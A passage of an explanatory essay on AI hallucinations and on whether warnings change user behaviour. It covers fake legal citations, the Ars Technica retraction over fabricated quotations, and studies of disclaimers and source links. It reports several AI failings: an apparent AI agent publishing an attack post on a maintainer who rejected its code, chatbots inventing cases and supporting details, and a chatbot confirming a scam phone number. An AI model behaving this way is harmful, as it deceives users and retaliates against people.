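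In 2026 the numbers began to fall. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. The counts for recent quarters may rise as Charlotin finds more decisions, but a fall while use is growing suggests that fewer AI-assisted filings now contain fake cases. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. He also thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. If he is right about the cause, the decline is weak evidence that people have learned to be careful.

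Some of the remaining errors are harder to count. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client did not need to give up, or relied on rulings that courts had since set aside. A citation checker will still confirm that those rulings exist.

### The Ars Technica retraction

Most of the people in Charlotin's database were not experts on AI, but Benj Edwards, the senior AI reporter at Ars Technica, published invented quotations in February 2026. He had written the explainer on ChatGPT's inventions that Willison recommended in April 2023, which argued for using the word "confabulation".

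The story was about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. After Shambaugh rejected a code change from what appeared to be an AI agent, a blog post attacking him was published under the agent's name. Ars Technica covered the dispute on Friday 13 February, under the names of Edwards and Kyle Orland, and attributed several quotations to Shambaugh's blog. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* gives one that was not on the blog, a remark about autonomous systems and the "tools and norms" that volunteer communities would need. Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that Ars Technica had not contacted him and that the quotations had never existed.

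On 15 February Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) retracted the article and called the quotations "a serious failure of our standards". It pointed out that the site had covered the risks of relying on AI for years and had a written policy that reflected them. Reports differ on when the article came down. 404 Media reported that it disappeared later on the Friday, while TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* says it was removed two days after publication.

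In a Bluesky statement, quoted at length in Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, Edwards explained that he had been working from bed with a fever and very little sleep. He tried an experimental tool, based on Anthropic's coding program Claude Code, that was meant to extract exact quotations from sources for his outline. When it failed, he asked ChatGPT why. He "inadvertently ended up with a paraphrased version of Shambaugh's words" and took it for the original. He took full responsibility, said Orland had "no role in this error", and insisted that humans had written the text of the article. Ars Technica later dismissed him.

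According to other accounts, Shambaugh's blog blocked AI tools. That could explain why the first tool failed, but Edwards gives no reason in the passages that Dupré quotes. If ChatGPT had the text of the blog and reworded it, Edwards mistook a paraphrase for a quotation. If ChatGPT could not read the blog, it made the words up without a source text, as when Willison gave it addresses of pages that did not exist. Edwards's word "paraphrased" suggests that ChatGPT had the text, although he also called the episode an "AI hallucination".

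Either way, Edwards already knew that a chatbot can produce convincing falsehoods. He was also using AI for a task that Willison had recommended in 2023, extracting material from a text the user can consult. That advice depends on the user going back to the text, but Edwards, feverish and in a hurry, published the quotations without comparing them with Shambaugh's blog. Knowing about the problem did not prevent this mistake, though he might have made more like it without that knowledge, and one case cannot show how often such knowledge protects people.

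## Which warnings change what users do

On 30 May 2023, three days after his post about *Mata v. Avianca*, Willison proposed a different kind of warning in *ChatGPT should include inline tips* (2023). He agreed with the journalist James Vincent that OpenAI's existing warnings did not work.

Willison thought the footer on ChatGPT's page was inadequate even for people who read it. "May produce inaccurate information" suggested an occasional mistake, but ChatGPT would invent more details to support a false answer, as it did when Schwartz asked about *Varghese*. Willison called this "Machiavellian levels of deception", which is stronger than "lie" and hard to reconcile with his view that the program has no intent. But users need to know about the behaviour, which the footer doesn't mention. Someone told only that answers may be inaccurate might reasonably ask ChatGPT if it is sure.

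### Inline tips

OpenAI was also training ChatGPT to include warnings in its answers. Willison found these unreliable because only some answers contained the warning when he sent the same request several times. He wanted a separate system to choose a suitable tip from a prepared list and show it beside the answer in a different visual style. He guessed that the list might already need hundreds of tips, and that choosing among them would take a separate language model. Because this system would be separate from ChatGPT, OpenAI could add or reword tips without risking ChatGPT's performance.

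In Willison's first mock-up, a user asks for tweets about whatever is trending on Pinterest, and a tip explains that the model has no internet access and that its training data ends in September 2021. An early draft of the tip began with "My data", but he changed it because he thought a tip should comment on the model's output and not appear to come from the model. In the second mock-up, a user asks for cases like the ones Schwartz wanted, and a tip warns that ChatGPT is "very likely to invent realistic cases that do not actually exist". This warning doesn't use the word "lie", but it is as blunt as "ChatGPT will lie to you" and far more useful to a lawyer.

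The programmer Max Woolf built a prototype that displays warnings with ChatGPT's answers, and tested it by asking about a case called "Max v. Woolf". The prototype displayed a warning about invented cases, but ChatGPT still described a plagiarism dispute between two authors in the High Court in London. Woolf then wrote that everyone was talking about the case on Twitter. The prototype displayed a warning that the model had no internet access, and ChatGPT replied that the interest was not surprising. Both warnings were relevant, but neither stopped ChatGPT from giving false answers.

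The same thing happened when Anthropic added tips to its chatbot Claude. On 27 July 2023 Willison asked Claude to summarize a nonexistent page whose address suggested he was abandoning Django, the framework he co-created. A tip warned that Claude could not visit links and that its responses might contain hallucinations. Claude summarized the page anyway. Anthropic's software had evidently recognized the link, so the company could have withheld the summary instead of labelling it. A tip makes more sense when the answer has a fair chance of being right.

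Some people who replied to Willison on Mastodon doubted that tips would be enough. One expected users to overlook the tips and wanted everyone to take a training course before using ChatGPT. Sam Wronski pointed out that OpenAI was encouraging other companies to build products on its models, and that changing ChatGPT's page would not fix those products. Willison answered that he was not trying to solve hallucination in general, and that it would be a big win if fewer ChatGPT users were "hoodwinked".

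A year later Willison sounded less hopeful. A Canadian named Dave Gaudreau had searched for a Facebook support number. *Meta AI directs Facebook users to fraudsters*, from heise online, recounts that he suspected the number he found might be a scam. He asked Meta's chatbot, which told him it was legitimate. The number belonged to fraudsters, and Meta offers users no telephone support. Willison (2024) commented that however many disclaimers a company adds, "this kind of misunderstanding from users is inevitable".

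Gaudreau was already suspicious, which is what a disclaimer is supposed to make users, but he mistakenly tried to settle his doubts by asking the chatbot. A general notice about errors would not have told him that he shouldn't rely on it for phone numbers, though a tip that it couldn't verify them might have. Willison's remark is convincing about general disclaimers, but it doesn't follow that his own proposal would have failed here.

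### General warnings in experiments

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on whether people catch a chatbot's errors. It separates three things a warning might change: whether users doubt an answer, whether they check it, and whether they rely on it. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but few measured doubt or checking directly. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Warnings about where a system tends to fail looked more promising but had been little studied, and no study had compared warnings with different kinds of content.

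*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports one of the clearest cases of a warning failing. In the trial, 186 fourth-year medical students chose between two possible diagnoses for each of three ambiguous cases. After each choice, the researchers showed them an argument for the other diagnosis and attributed it to ChatGPT. Half the students also saw a prominent notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it.

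The students were giving ChatGPT's advice about half the weight that people gave to advisers in earlier research, which Kıyak and colleagues suggest left the notice little room to reduce it further. The estimate is also imprecise, since the data fit anything from a halving of the odds that a student switched answers to more than a doubling. And because the cases were ambiguous by design, switching was not necessarily a mistake. Since these students were already sceptical, the trial is weaker evidence about the trusting newcomer Willison had in mind.

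*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested the same notice on a more general sample. In the first of two experiments, 603 American adults read either an unrelated article or a one-sided case for trickle-down economics that ChatGPT had helped write. They then rated their agreement with statements about the economy and their trust in AI-generated information. Adding the notice after the article had no significant effect on either rating.

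A second group read a blunter message before the article, a 174-word warning that AI systems repeat human biases, cannot tell accurate information from inaccurate, and can produce claims that are "outright false". The warning lowered their trust in AI, but the article swayed them about as much as it swayed readers who had no warning.

For the second experiment, with 620 people, the researchers used an article that contained invented experts and statistics. Their longer warning now mentioned that AI tools can "invent fake evidence". It lowered trust again and slightly reduced the article's influence on readers' views, but the reduction was not statistically significant. A correction after the article, which said fact-checkers had found some of its arguments misleading, significantly reduced its influence. Readers who got both the warning and the correction held views that the researchers could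 not distinguish from those of people who had never read the article.

The correction did not do significantly better than the warning in a direct comparison, so the results don't prove that warnings are useless. But they suggest that a warning works better when readers also learn what is wrong with the text. A chatbot's owner can seldom provide that information, because a system that could detect false statements could usually leave them out.

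### Evidence that a general warning can help

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, got a better result with a warning worded almost the same as the footer Willison had criticized. They showed 419 people 18 questions each, with answers from GPT-3.5. A third of the answers were genuine, a third contained subtle fabrications and a third obvious ones. In one example, they had the model change "white" to "pale violet hue" for the subtle version and to neon green for the obvious one. For about half the participants, every answer came with a notice that it might contain inaccurate information "about people, places, or facts".

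With the notice, participants identified 32% of the subtle fabrications and 57% of the obvious ones as inaccurate, compared with 25% and 48% without it. The notice did not make people more suspicious of genuine answers, a common worry about general warnings. It had no significant effect on how often they liked or shared fabricated answers, although they disliked them more often.

Participants had to rate the accuracy of every answer, which itself reminded them to think about accuracy. People who use ChatGPT at work get no such reminder and may not look at the footer at all. Even with that reminder, participants who were shown the notice missed about two thirds of the subtle fabrications. An invented court case with a correctly formatted citation is more like those fabrications than like a claim about neon green.

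The other encouraging result, on reliance, comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). In the study, 400 people answered hard reasoning questions from a law school admission test, then received advice from GPT-4o and could answer again. The advice was right half the time. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to the problem.

When the advice contradicted their first answer, participants who didn't see the reminder followed good advice 66% of the time and bad advice 56% of the time. With the reminder, the figures were 71% and 44%. Bo and colleagues divide the rate for good advice by the rate for bad advice, so someone who can't tell the difference scores 1. The score was about 1.2 without the reminder and about 1.6 with it.

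Two more elaborate designs did less well. One highlighted words where the model's uncertainty was high, and the other gave a hint about the answer without stating it. Both made people reject more bad advice on the law questions, but neither significantly improved the combined score. Blanchard and colleagues cite this experiment as the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. This is odd, because only the plain reminder helped people rely on the model more appropriately.

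The result is still fragile. Each person answered only two of the law questions, and the improvement in the combined score only just reached statistical significance and did not appear in a second task, estimating the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. The researchers expect people to start ignoring a fixed reminder once they have seen it often.

These experiments also have a more general problem as a test of Willison's slogan. A warning is useful mainly because it prompts people to check, but Bo and colleagues asked their participants not to consult outside sources. People who doubted the advice could only think harder. A lawyer who doubts a citation can look it up, so even a vague suspicion may be enough to prevent the mistake.

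### Blunter wording

None of these experiments compares "ChatGPT will lie to you" with a milder sentence. The closest is a test of increasingly explicit warnings about sycophancy. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. One group saw no label. The others saw a banner throughout the conversation:

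- The mildest stated that the chatbot was AI, not human.
- A more explicit one warned that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The strongest added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The mildest banner changed nothing the researchers measured. The other two made people trust the chatbot less and rate it as less objective, but the effects were small, at less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Neither had a significant effect on how much people believed they were in the right, or on their willingness to apologize or make amends. The estimates are compatible with a small benefit for people's belief that they were in the right, but not a large one.

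If "lie" works in the same way, Willison was probably right that a blunt word gets through to people, but may have been wrong to expect it to protect them. The comparison is imperfect because flattery is harder to check than a false fact. A user can't look up who was to blame for a quarrel, for example. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that the banners did not reduce users' feeling of being understood and cared for, which may be how flattery persuades. An invented citation doesn't give users that feeling, and Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether labels are equally weak against hallucinations.

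Their result also complicates the case for specific warnings, because the second banner described a precise failure but did little to improve people's judgement. However, that banner stayed on the screen throughout the conversation without indicating which replies were flattery, whereas Willison's tips would appear only with the requests that needed them.

### Specific warnings and sources

The main evidence for that kind of warning comes from a study of image and text classifiers, not chatbots. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) recruited 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, and some saw suggestions from a simulated AI system described to them as 90% accurate. A third group also saw a note whenever an item belonged to a category the system did badly on, such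 as a note that it confused two kinds of bird 80% of the time.

People with the notes were more accurate than people working alone on the reviews and the birds, but not on the satellite images, where people already scored about 90% without help. Blanchard and colleagues overstate this result by describing it as an improvement across three domains. Adding the notes to the same AI system also did not significantly improve overall accuracy.

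The notes clearly helped with one pair of woodpeckers. People who saw only the system's suggestions did worse on these birds than people working alone, because they accepted its mistakes. The notes removed that disadvantage. But they did not improve accuracy on the fake-review items they flagged. Cabrera and colleagues think people didn't know what to do with the information. Knowing that the system is often wrong about short reviews doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular short review is fake.

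The researchers also concluded that the notes made people rely more on the system's other suggestions. This helped in the experiment, where 95% of the suggestions without a note were correct. The same reliance could be dangerous with a chatbot, where users might take the absence of a tip as a sign that an answer was safe. To avoid this, Willison's list of hundreds of tips would have had to cover most of the common failures, but people are more likely to ignore tips the more often they appear.

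Giving people something to check may work better than telling them to be careful. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult questions with answers from an imaginary chatbot called Theta. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
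|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with correct answers and reduced it with wrong ones, which is what a good warning should do. Without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with correct ones, because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong.

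Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not account for the whole difference. The sources were real and mostly relevant. Links to pages that don't exist, like those ChatGPT produced in 2023, could make a wrong answer more convincing to people who never open them.

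### Willison's advice as models improved

Willison's later advice focused less on distrust and more on how to check a model's output. In 2024 he advised users to "distrust and verify". In March 2025, in his post on hallucinations in code, he argued that an invented software library is a fairly harmless mistake because the program fails as soon as someone runs it. He worried more about code that runs without an error but does the wrong thing, which a programmer will find only by testing it.

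Willison's view of factual questions changed more. In April 2023 he wrote that ChatGPT was not for finding truthful answers, but two years later he decided that AI-assisted search had become good enough for research. AI-assisted search has its own hidden errors. In February 2025 he drew attention to omissions in AI-written research reports. These are hard to catch because readers can follow links to check what a report says, but not to find what it left out.

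That September he recommended follow-up prompts from Mike Caulfield, such as asking a model for the evidence for and against what it has just said. This resembles Schwartz's mistake of asking ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, except that a chatbot with a working search tool can return pages that the user can open. Schwartz got only another assurance.

Courts recorded fewer invented citations as 2026 went on, which Charlotin attributes mostly to better models and tools. The remaining mistakes can be harder to spot, such as relying on a real ruling that a court has since set aside.

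"Don't trust anything it says" is poor advice about a system that is usually right. People who follow it lose many good answers, and those who notice how often the chatbot is right will probably stop following it. A better rule is to check when the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm it would do, outweighs the trouble of checking. Even a small chance of an invented ruling justifies checking a court filing, because the error could bring a fine and a lawyer can look up the case in minutes. Software could also recognize most requests for case law and show a link to a legal database beside the answer, much as Willison proposed in 2023.
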